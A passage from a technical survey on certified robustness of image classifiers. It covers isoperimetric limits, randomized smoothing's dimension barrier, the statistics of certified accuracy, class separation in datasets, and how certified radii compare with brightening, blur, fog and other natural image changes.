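| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | A given change never alters a confident label | All images of the given size | 2,077 neurons |
| Athavale and colleagues | Confident neighbours agree, or a confident input agrees with all its neighbours | A large box of sensor readings or other non-image data | 500 neurons |
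| Fukuda and colleagues | Neighbours' scores differ by at most a set amount | For images, a small box around one image | 9,518 neurons |

Athavale and colleagues put the limit of earlier global verifiers at tens of neurons. That fits the program they compare theirs with, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen had already verified much larger networks, using the score gap to measure confidence. All these limits apply to networks checked after training. Leino and colleagues avoid the search over pairs by building the property into the network, but the network then gives no answer for inputs in the band.

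### How close the boundary has to be

For random noise, mathematics gives a sharp limit on the certifiable set. Draw every value of an image independently from a standard normal distribution, and suppose that the classifier labels half of such draws A and half B. The limit comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. It concerns what happens when a set is enlarged by adding every point within distance r of it. Among all sets of a given probability, the one that gains least is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space of probability one half grows to Φ(r), where Φ is the normal distribution function from the smoothing formula. The rest is subtraction:

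1. A and all points within r of A have a probability of at least Φ(r).
2. A alone has probability 1/2, so points labelled B within r of A have at least Φ(r) − 1/2.
3. By the same reasoning, points labelled A within r of B have at least Φ(r) − 1/2.
4. Together, at least 2Φ(r) − 1 of the probability lies within r of the other class.

If a classifier divides standard Gaussian noise equally between two classes, at least 68% of the noise lies within distance 1 of the decision boundary, 95% within 2 and 99.7% within 3. No such classifier can therefore have a certified radius of 3 on more than 0.3% of the noise, regardless of its design or training. These bounds hold in any number of dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, two random draws are typically 78 apart, yet nearly all draws are within 3 of the boundary.

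The limit is looser when the classes split the noise unequally. If a class has probability Φ(a), the points within distance r of it have probability at least Φ(a + r). For a class that receives one draw in a thousand, this minimum is only 1.8% at distance 1 but 46% at distance 3. For a class that receives one draw in a billion, it is 0.14% at distance 3. A classifier that puts nearly all noise in one class can therefore be certifiable on nearly all of it. The limit is tighter when there are more classes of equal size. With ten, at most 11% of the noise can have a certified radius of 1, compared with 32% for two.

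The same limit also applies to image space. Applying Φ to each normal value spreads it evenly between 0 and 1 and shrinks all distances by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. A classifier that splits the cube into two equal halves must therefore have at least 2Φ(√(2π)·r) − 1 of the volume within an l2 distance r of the other class. That is 79% for r = 0.5 and 98.8% for r = 1. At r = 0.1, at most 80.2% of the cube can be certifiable, so the classifier that reads only the top-left value is almost the best possible, with 80% certifiable. The l-infinity radii in common use are so small that the limit excludes little of the cube. At 8/255 it allows 94% to be certifiable, and the same classifier reaches that.

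These percentages are shares of the cube's volume, which is almost all random static, so they don't measure how many photographs can be certified. A network that labels almost all static "frog" could be certifiable on nearly the whole cube but not on any photograph.

Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended this kind of argument to data that are not uniform. Let U be the highest density that a class's images reach anywhere in the cube, on a scale where uniform static has density 1. If the classifier gives that class at most half of the cube, the share of the class's images that it can both label correctly and certify at an l2 radius r is at most U(1 − Φ(√(2π)·r)). This limit is useful only when U is modest, and in high dimensions U is easily enormous. If the images avoid the darkest 7% of the range in each of 3,072 values, they occupy about 10^-97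 of the cube, so U is about 10^97 and the limit exceeds 100%, and therefore proves nothing, until r reaches about 8.4. Avoiding those dark values does not make the images more robust, because they fill a slightly smaller cube in which the original argument works just as well.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Gilmer and colleagues, studies the distance to the nearest error, which differs from the distance to a changed prediction. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses this distinction to sort the theorems in the field. In the 2018 paper, classifiers must tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres have radii of 1.0 and 1.3, so the two classes never touch. Several networks trained on this task labelled most random points correctly, but those points were close to a misclassified one. An isoperimetric inequality for spheres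 explains this. If a classifier errs on one in a million points of the inner sphere in 3,072 dimensions, at least half of that sphere lies within about 0.09 of an error.

However, a classifier that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 makes no errors and has a certified radius of 0.15 at every data point. The theorem's limit on the radius depends on the error rate, so it allows a perfect classifier to have large radii. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that its theory predicts will nearly match this classifier on the spheres with a modest amount of data, while ordinary networks are very hard to train to the same standard when the dimension is high.

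For photographs, the evidence suggests that current networks are less robust than geometry allows. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated from samples how strongly real datasets concentrate, and concluded that concentration is "not the sole reason" why classifiers are vulnerable. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) searched around each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was near. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next, so the nearby boundary isn't confined to a few directions. But adversarial training moved the boundary farther away, and the training method affected the distance much more than the architecture or the accuracy did. A limit set by the images alone would be the same for all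 these networks, so at least the ordinarily trained ones had not reached it.

### The dimension barrier for randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies l2 balls, while many attacks and benchmarks use the l-infinity norm. The corners of an l-infinity ball of radius ε lie at an l2 distance of ε√d from its centre, so an l2 certificate of radius R covers the whole l-infinity ball only if ε is at most R/√d. For ImageNet, √d is about 388, so R = 1 guarantees an l-infinity radius of 0.0026, or 0.66 of a grey level. Pixel values in an image file change by at least one level, so that l-infinity ball contains no other image file. Covering an l-infinity radius of 8/255 would take an l2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, this requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

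The conversion alone does not show whether some other noise would do better. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit for a very wide class of noise, drawn independently and from the same distribution for each value. The limit applies to lp norms, which give more weight to the largest change as p grows. For p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), up to a constant factor. In the l-infinity norm this rate is 1/√d, the same as the conversion gives, so no noise in this class can improve on Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor. Noise spread uniformly over an l-infinity ball is worse, with a limit that shrinks as 1/d.

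A simple base classifier shows why. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per value and an attacker brightens every value of an ImageNet picture by 8/255, or 0.031. Averaging all 150,528 values cancels most of the noise and leaves a standard deviation of 0.0013, so the attack moves the average by 24 standard deviations. A base classifier that only compares average brightness with a threshold could vote A on practically every noisy copy of the original and B on practically every noisy copy of the brightened picture. A certifier that uses only the vote at the original can't rule out this base classifier, so it can't certify the change. The same calculation works for any independent noise with a finite variance.

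A related limit applies to l2 radii. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a theorem of Wu and colleagues for any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. If pA is the probability of the winning label, the theorem bounds the certified l2 radius by 5/√d times the radius of a ball around the origin that contains roughly a share pA of the noise. The paper concludes that the certified radius shrinks as d grows, which holds if the total length of the noise stays fixed. But with Gaussian noise of a fixed standard deviation σ per value, the typical length grows as σ√d, so the bound stays near 5σ in any dimension.

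These theorems limit the radius relative to the noise, so a classifier that tolerated more noise would have larger radii. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) cites Cohen and colleagues' argument that larger images allow stronger noise. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, and averaging 49 noisy values divides the noise by seven. If classification didn't need the fine detail, an ImageNet classifier could tolerate seven times the noise, and its l-infinity radius would match that of the CIFAR-10 classifier. In practice, classifiers lose much of their accuracy before the noise reaches that level, as happened in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments.

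The barrier also assumes that the certifier uses nothing except the vote under one kind of noise. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing* describes double sampling, a method that adds the vote under a second, truncated distribution. Its inventors prove that it can certify l2 radii that grow in proportion to √d, which would cancel the loss in the conversion to l-infinity. These theorems don't cover interval bounds and Lipschitz bounds computed directly in the l-infinity norm, because those bounds use the network's weights instead of treating the network as a black box.

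## What test-set results show about images outside the test set

Certified accuracy summarizes thousands of separate proofs, each about one test image and its near-copies. None of these proofs covers the new images that users will want to classify. Certified accuracy can still support a conclusion about new images, but that inference relies on sampling theory.

### Certified accuracies in 2026

LipNeXt, the family of networks that Hu and colleagues scaled up to two billion parameters, has the highest l2 results among Lipschitz methods. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet is 41.2% at radius 36/255. The network misclassifies 43.0% of the images and classifies the other 15.8% correctly but without a large enough certified radius. The radius is so small that an attacker who changes values by one grey level each can change only 1,296 of the 150,528. At radius 1, LipNeXt reaches 22.4%, compared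 with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network in the same comparison, but that result is from a separate network, trained for the larger radius, whose ordinary accuracy is only 41.0%.

On CIFAR-10, a single LipNeXt network reaches a certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Its training data included synthetic images from a diffusion model. Without those images, enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset.

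For the l-infinity norm, the leading training methods combine attacked images with interval bounds, and a solver then checks each test image. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, also train the network to imitate a second one trained on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, their method reaches 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255, where SortNet, an earlier architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1, reaches 40.4%. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports 14.1% at 1/255 for ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

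| Dataset | Norm and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | l-infinity, 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
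| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% | Melis and colleagues, for SortNet |
| MNIST | l-infinity, 0.3 | 98.9% | 94.0% | Melis and colleagues |

Randomized smoothing does much better on ImageNet. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues introduced a version in which a diffusion model removes the noise from each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. They reported a certified accuracy of 71% at an l2 radius of 0.5, more than three times the radius at which LipNeXt reaches 41.2%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which follows their set-up, uses a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 88.6%, so smoothing benefits from a far stronger network. But according to Hu and colleagues, most evaluations of smoothing cover at most 1,000 images because it takes so much computation.

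These results don't form a single ranking of methods, even on one dataset, because they depend on the norm, the radius and, with smoothing, the noise level. On CIFAR-10, neither the l2 ball of radius 108/255 nor the l-infinity ball of radius 2/255 contains the other. Changing one value by 108 grey levels stays within the l2 ball but not the l-infinity ball, while changing every value by two levels stays within the l-infinity ball but gives an l2 distance of 111/255, just outside the l2 ball. Among four robust training methods that Risse and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10, adversarial training had the lowest error at radius 1/255 and the highest at 8/255. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that on MNIST, basic smoothing with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 69.0% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1. With σ = 0.5, it still has 70.6% at radius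 1. The zero occurs because the noise level and the number of samples limit any certified radius, so it isn't evidence that the classifier is fragile there.

A low certified accuracy can also mean that the network is hard to analyse. *LiST* (2026) states that the true share of test images that are robustly correct lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. For Melis and colleagues' network at 8/255, these limits are 35.8% and 36.7%, so the true share is known to within 0.9 percentage points. The network that it learned to imitate may well be more robust, since it withstood the same attacks on 42.0% of images, but this remains unproven because the solver couldn't verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

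### From 10,000 proofs to an estimate

Suppose that the test images are independent draws from some distribution, and that the developers settled on the network before they used those images. A new image from the same distribution then has some fixed probability p of getting a correct answer with a certified radius of at least r. The certified accuracy on n test images, written p̂, is an estimate of p. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off it can be:

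P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet each have 10,000 test images, which makes t 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. Given LipNeXt's 55.8%, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that between 54.4% and 57.2% of new images from the CIFAR-10 distribution would be classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 108/255. A related inequality, by Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, gives the same margin for all radii at once. With 1,000 test images the margin is 4.3 points, and with 500 it is 6.1.

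This result implies that no attacker limited to that radius could reduce the network's accuracy on such images below 54.4%. However, this claim about new images is an estimate that depends on how the test images were chosen, and only the individual certificates are proofs.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to a classifier that depends on the test images, and such a classifier can do much worse on new images than on the test set. In an extreme case, a program could store all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with their labels, return the stored label for any input within 8/255 of one of them, and return "cat" for everything else. Its certified accuracy on the test set at 8/255 would be 100%, and every certificate would be valid, but its accuracy on new images would be about 10%.

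Researchers have used the same public test sets for years and tend to keep what scores well on them. If someone picks the best of 1,000 networks, all fixed in advance, the margin of error for 10,000 images grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 points. That margin isn't guaranteed when each new design builds on test results for the last one. Margins of this size also make small leads hard to interpret. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues' method is 0.3 points ahead of the next-best method for ordinary ReLU networks. Comparing two networks on the same images removes some of the sampling error, but results also vary from one training run to the next. De Palma trained each main network six times and gives a 95% interval of ±0.5 points at 8/255 for the average over runs. That interval covers the variation between training runs, but not the uncertainty about new images.

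Certified accuracy also depends on which test images are used. To save computation, De Palma certified some networks only on the first 500 images of each test set. A network for the shrunken ImageNet pictures has a certified accuracy of 5.6% on those 500 images, while the same method averages 14.1% in the main evaluation. Random sampling would produce a gap this large less than one time in a million, so the first 500 images are evidently not a fair sample, perhaps because the dataset lists its images by category.

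Even a fair sample supports an estimate only for images that come from the same source under the same conditions.

### Certificates at run time

Computing a certificate doesn't require a label, so a deployed system can compute one for every image it receives. This answers much of the objection that certified balls cover almost none of image space, because each new image is the centre of its own ball. With a Lipschitz network, the extra computation is negligible, and even smoothing can run on small hardware. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, two inexpensive single-board computers. Exact solvers can be much slower, and De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image.

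With standard smoothing, each certificate has a small chance of being false, so false certificates can accumulate over long use. At a 0.1% chance per image, a system that handles a million images a day could issue up to 1,000 false certificates a day on average. Its operator can make that chance far smaller while only slightly reducing the certified radius.

A run-time certificate also helps when an attacker has already altered the image. Suppose the attacker can move an image by at most r, and the altered image has a certified radius of at least r. The original then lies inside the certified ball around the altered image, so the classifier would have given it the same answer. The attacker may still be able to remove the certificate. If the original has a certified radius of 1.5r, a shift of r may leave only 0.5r. For a Lipschitz network, an image is guaranteed to keep a radius of at least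 r after the attack only if it started with at least 2r, so the relevant figure is the certified accuracy at twice the attacker's radius. LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 81.7% at 36/255 and 68.6% at 72/255. Against an attacker limited to 36/255, it is therefore guaranteed to classify 68.6% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 36/255.

None of this shows that the answer to a new image is correct, because the image has no label to compare it with. Published certified accuracies also don't show how often a certified answer is correct, because they count only images that are both certified and correctly classified. On ImageNet at 36/255, LipNeXt is correct and certified on 41.2% of images and wrong on 43.0%. The share of certified answers that are correct could therefore be anywhere from 49%, if all the wrong answers are certified, to 100%, if none are. On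 CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives a range of 92% to 100%. The true values are probably well above the lower ends, because networks tend to have wider margins on images they get right. Researchers could easily find these values by counting the certified errors on a labelled test set. An operator who intends to treat certificates as a sign of reliability needs that count more than the certified accuracy.

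There are also guarantees that do involve the true label. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, use conformal prediction, in which the system returns a set of labels instead of a single one. It works as follows for a permitted error rate of 10%:

1. Take 999 labelled images that the network hasn't trained on, and give each a score that is high when the network's output fits the true label badly.
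2. Use the 900th-lowest score as a threshold.
3. For a new image, compute the score of every possible label and return all the labels that don't exceed the threshold.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, the set contains its true label with a probability of at least 90%. To keep this guarantee when an attacker can move the image by up to ε, the system uses each label's lowest possible score in the ball. For a score with Lipschitz constant L, subtracting Lε is enough. This makes the sets larger, and a set that lists every label satisfies the guarantee but gives the operator no information. Massena and colleagues also stress that the guarantee is an average over images, so the sets can miss the true label far more often for some kinds of image than for others.

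Statistical guarantees of this sort are easy to get wrong. A theorem about how ordinary conformal sets perform under attack contained an error, which a later paper repeated. Massena and colleagues found the error, which they describe as a form of overfitting, and avoid it by measuring the effect of attacks on a separate set of labelled images.

### How far apart the images are

A proof at a test image also applies to any new image that falls inside the certified ball. Distances between the images in a dataset give an idea of how often that happens. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. On CIFAR-10 the smallest l-infinity distance was 0.212, almost seven times the usual radius of 0.031. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image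 of another class was 0.220.

| Dataset | Usual l-infinity radius | Smallest l-infinity distance between classes, Yang and colleagues | The same in smaller samples, Risse and colleagues | Smallest l2 distance between classes, Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.88 | 3.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.27 | 3.61 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | | |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | | |
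| German traffic signs | 0.016 | | 0.07 | 0.90 |

These minimum distances are less reliable than they look, because a larger sample can only make them smaller. Risse and colleagues used 10,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and their l-infinity minimums for both datasets are larger than those Yang and colleagues found in the full training sets. Both groups also cleaned their data. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, including a duplicate that appears under different labels. Yang and colleagues found three more pairs of duplicates in Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet classes.

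The distances between differently labelled images limit which certificates can exist, because certified balls around those images can't overlap. Risse and colleagues write that accuracy and robustness must conflict on CIFAR-10 from a radius of about 0.25, but the conflict starts at half the distance between the closest such images, which is around 0.135 in their sample and 0.106 in the full training set. Both radii are far above 8/255. The limit is much tighter for German traffic signs, where an l2 radius of 0.5, modest by the standards of smoothing, is impossible for the closest pair.

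Images of the same class could be closer together, and there is less evidence about their distances. In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) plotted the l2 distance from each of 500 CIFAR-10 training images to its nearest neighbour of any class. They concluded that the distance isn't too small except for "probably a very small fraction" of images. A sample this small could easily miss near-duplicates. Certified balls around CIFAR-10 images therefore rarely contain another image from the dataset, though some may.

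Yang and colleagues prove that if any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every image correctly and is robust at each of them with radius r. This classifier picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the input, much as in Leino and colleagues' proof for finite sets of points. If an image of a cat is changed by less than r, it is still less than r from a cat image and more than r from every image of another class, so the classifier still answers "cat". By this argument, certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 are low because current training and verification methods are limited, since its classes are far enough apart for an accurate and robust classifier to exist.

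However, building the classifier in the proof requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and a developer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a sample doesn't guarantee separation in the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs of images from different classes must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

The same gaps that make accurate, robust classification possible also keep the certificates from covering new images. The two closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 0.212 apart in l-infinity distance. Balls of radius 8/255 around both images cover less than a third of the straight line between them, and a typical pair is much farther apart. A new image will almost always fall outside every ball, where the certificates guarantee nothing about the classifier's answer.

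### Weighting cells by expected use

Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, try to combine local results into a single reliability figure. They divide the input space into small cells and weight each one by how often the system will meet inputs from it. A description of how often each kind of input occurs in use is called an operational profile. If wᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier gets such an input wrong, the overall probability of an error is

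λ = Σ wᵢλᵢ.

Suppose cells with a total weight of 90% have no errors, cells with a total weight of 7% have an error rate of 2%, and nobody has examined the remaining 3%. Counting every unexamined input as an error gives an error probability of at most 0 + 0.0014 + 0.03 = 3.14%, almost all of it from the unexamined cells.

A certificate can show that λᵢ is zero for a cell if the whole cell lies inside the certified ball, the classifier's answer at the centre is correct, and every image in the cell has the same true label. The measured gaps between classes make the last condition plausible for small cells, but they don't prove it. The method also needs a correct label for each cell and weights that match actual use. Zhao and colleagues name the shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of scaling up as obstacles, and they demonstrated the method on simplified cases.

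For photographs, the cell weights are the hardest part to estimate. The space of CIFAR-10-size images divides into about 10^3,699 cells that each fit inside an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255. Most have practically no weight, but an analyst has to find out which ones have more. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool for this problem, estimates the probability that the next item will belong to a new category as the share of sampled items that are alone in their category. Two CIFAR-10 images can share a cell only if no pixel value differs by more than 16/255, which makes them near-duplicates. In a sample of 10,000 images, nearly every one would be alone in its cell, so the estimated probability that the next image falls in a new cell is close to 100%. The certified cells would then have a total weight close to zero, and the bound on λ would be close to 1.

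An analyst can get around this in two ways. The first is to fit a smooth density to the sampled images and calculate the weights from it, but the result then depends on the shape of a density in 3,072 dimensions, which nobody can check closely. The second is to draw cells at random according to the operational profile, label and certify the image in each, and average the results. This requires no list of cells and no density. The average is the ordinary certified accuracy on a random sample of images from actual use, with the same margin of 1.4 points for 10,000 images.

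## How certified radii compare with natural changes in images

At the radii in current use, a certificate for one photograph almost never covers the next photograph of the same scene. The pixel values nearly always differ between the two because the light shifts, the lens is slightly out of focus, or the software compresses the file a little more. People ignore such differences, so a certificate that covered them would be useful.

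### One grey level of brightness

Suppose that every value in an image rises by one grey level out of 255, which hardly anybody would notice. Each of the d values changes by 1/255, so the l2 distance is

√(d × (1/255)²) = √d / 255.

This is 1.52 for ImageNet and 0.22 for CIFAR-10. A certificate of radius 1 around an ImageNet photograph therefore doesn't cover the same photograph one level brighter, and a certificate of radius 36/255 (0.14) around a CIFAR-10 image doesn't either. (A value that is already at 255 can't rise, so an image with large white areas moves slightly less.)

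| Dataset | Norm and radius | Uniform brightening covered, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | l2, 127/255 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet | l2, 1 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet | l2, 3.8 (the most that smoothing with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples can certify) | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 108/255 | 1.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 8 |

A figure below 1 means the certificate does not cover any uniform brightening of an image file. The first row gives the radius at which Cohen and colleagues reported 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet.

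Uniform brightening is an unfavourable case for l2 certificates, because raising every value by one level gives the greatest l2 length possible for a change of at most one level per value. The l-infinity length of that change is 1/255 whatever the size of the image, so an l-infinity radius of 8/255 covers brightening by eight levels. Eight levels is still a small change in exposure. Doubling the light a camera lets in (one "stop") raises a mid-grey value of 118 to about 162 under the usual encoding, a change of 44 levels.

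The classifier may still give the brighter image the same label, but there is no proof that it will. A certified radius has to hold in the worst direction, and brightening is only one direction among thousands. Predictions can be stable far beyond that radius. For a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet picture has a typical length of 194, about a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at that noise level. Even so, the base classifier gives most noisy copies of a certified image the same label. Stability under random noise doesn't imply stability under brightening, which has to be tested.

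### Shifts, rotations, blur and compression

A small camera movement changes pixel values a lot wherever the image has an edge. For example, a CIFAR-sized image might show a plain square, 16 pixels wide, that is brighter than its background by half the range from black to white. If the square moves one pixel to the right, one column of 16 pixels darkens and another brightens. With three colour values per pixel, 96 values change by 0.5 each, so the l2 distance is 0.5 × √96, or about 4.9. The l-infinity distance is 0.5, about sixteen times the usual radius of 8/255. If the square's edges fade over four pixels, the l2 distance halves and the l-infinity distance falls to 0.125, which is still about four times the usual radius.

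Rotating the sharp-edged square by one degree about its centre gives an l2 distance of about 0.56, and rotating it by five degrees gives 2.8. These figures assume that each edge pixel takes the average brightness of the area it covers. For a square half as wide as an ImageNet picture, the one-pixel shift gives a distance of 13 and the one-degree rotation about 10. Real photographs have many more edges than one square, and most are softer, so these distances are only a rough guide.

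For other changes there are measurements. CIFAR-10-C is a set of CIFAR-10 test images that Hendrycks and Dietterich altered by program in 2019, with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, report the average l2 distance between the clean and the corrupted images:

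| Corruption | Mildest level | Most severe level |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 2.98 |
| Pixelation | 1.25 | 3.04 |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 2.38 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 5.34 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 12.95 |
| Motion blur | 2.40 | 4.97 |
| Contrast | 2.80 | 9.51 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 10.20 |
| Snow | 2.92 | 12.17 |

Only one of the 75 averages, for the mildest defocus blur, is below 1. It is 0.43, slightly more than 108/255 (about 0.424), the largest radius at which Hu and colleagues reported results for CIFAR-10. Because 0.43 is an average, some images with little detail will stay inside a certified ball of that radius after a mild blur.

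### Distance and meaning

Enlarging a certified l2 ball to cover ordinary changes soon makes it include images of different objects. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. The l2 distance between the two pictures is 19. At 224 by 224 pixels, brightening every pixel by 12 or 13 grey levels changes an image by about the same distance, but leaves a goldfinch easily recognizable. In a second photograph, they replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry, at a distance of 22. According to the paper, random noise with the same l2 norms is imperceptible.

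This can happen because small objects occupy few pixels. If replacing an object changes its values by about 0.3 each, a change of length 19 can alter about 4,000 values, which make up a patch 37 pixels square, or less than 3% of the picture. A certificate that covered a brightening by 13 levels would also require the classifier to answer "goldfinch" for the pineapple. The l-infinity norm has the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and both are ImageNet classes. Brightening the cat picture by 16 levels is a change of the same l-infinity size.

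Another distance might rank changes better. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone who had the distance could label a new image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

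One imperfect alternative to l2 distance is LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS distance increased with the severity of a corruption more consistently than l2 distance did. For elastic distortion, which warps the picture, l2 distance fell from 7.4 to 4.8 as severity increased. LPIPS also tracked an ordinary network's error rates better, except for noise. But the shape of an LPIPS ball depends on the network used to measure distance, so a proof about every image inside the ball would have to bound that network as well as the classifier.

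### Smoothed classifiers on corrupted images

A certificate for a clear photograph rarely covers the foggy version, but an operator can compute a new one for the foggy photograph. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) measured how large such radii are for smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C and on ImageNet-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to ImageNet. They averaged the certified radius over all images, counting a misclassified image as zero, so the average falls both when the classifier makes more errors and when its correct answers have smaller radii.

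For a network trained on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues proposed, the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 fell 21%, from 0.461 for clean images to 0.363 for corrupted ones. On ImageNet it fell 57%, from 0.600 to 0.256. The kind of corruption mattered more than how far it moved the image. Brightening and fog move CIFAR-10 images about equally far, by 7.1 and 6.8 on average over the five severity levels in Kireev and colleagues' table. Brightening reduced the average radius only to 0.439, while fog reduced it to 0.187 and lower contrast to 0.137.

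Smoothed classifiers handled brightening well. They remained about as accurate and certifiable on the brightened images, which had moved about fifteen times as far as the average certified radius, even though no certificate at the original image guaranteed this.

To explain the large effect of fog, Sun and colleagues added a wave pattern with an l2 norm of 4 to each CIFAR-10 image and varied its frequency. Patterns that change slowly across the picture, as fog does, brought the average certified radius below 0.3, while fine patterns reduced it much less. The results were similar for smoothed classifiers trained with three different methods. Natural images contain little fine-grained variation, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Training on noise therefore protects a network more against fine patterns than against broad ones.

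Sun and colleagues also proposed FourierMix as a remedy. It alters the training images at all frequencies and penalizes the network when its predictions differ across altered copies of an image. The average radius on corrupted images rose from 0.363 to 0.460 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.256 to about 0.40 for ImageNet. Most of the gain seems to come from the penalty, since a similar penalty without FourierMix already raised the averages to 0.439 and 0.395. Broad changes remained difficult on ImageNet, where the improved classifiers had an average radius of about 0.75 on clean images but 0.24 on images with fog, frost and similar corruptions.

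The paper concludes that certified models are not ready for real-world use and that the drop makes their guarantees "useless". The second claim is too strong, because every certificate issued for a foggy image is still true, and no one is misled when the classifier doesn't issue one. The measurements show that certified accuracy on clean images overestimates certified accuracy in fog. They date from 2021 and cover only smoothing, so they may not hold for newer denoising methods or for Lipschitz networks.

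### Adversarial training and natural shifts

Experiments on networks without certificates suggest that training for robustness in a small ball can help with natural changes. Kireev and colleagues trained networks on attacked images (adversarial training) and tested them on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. An ordinary network classified 74.6% of these images correctly. Adversarial training raised this to 82.7% with an l-infinity radius of 1/255 and to 83.4% with an l2 radius of 0.1. On average, the corrupted images were between 4 and 130 times that l2 radius away from the originals, so the benefit extended well outside the ball used in training.

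With the usual l-infinity radius of 8/255, however, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly below that of the ordinary network. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the loss of accuracy on clean images that comes with larger radii. Certified networks also lose accuracy on clean images, often more of it. SortNet, for example, classifies only 54.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, which is lower than an ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted images.

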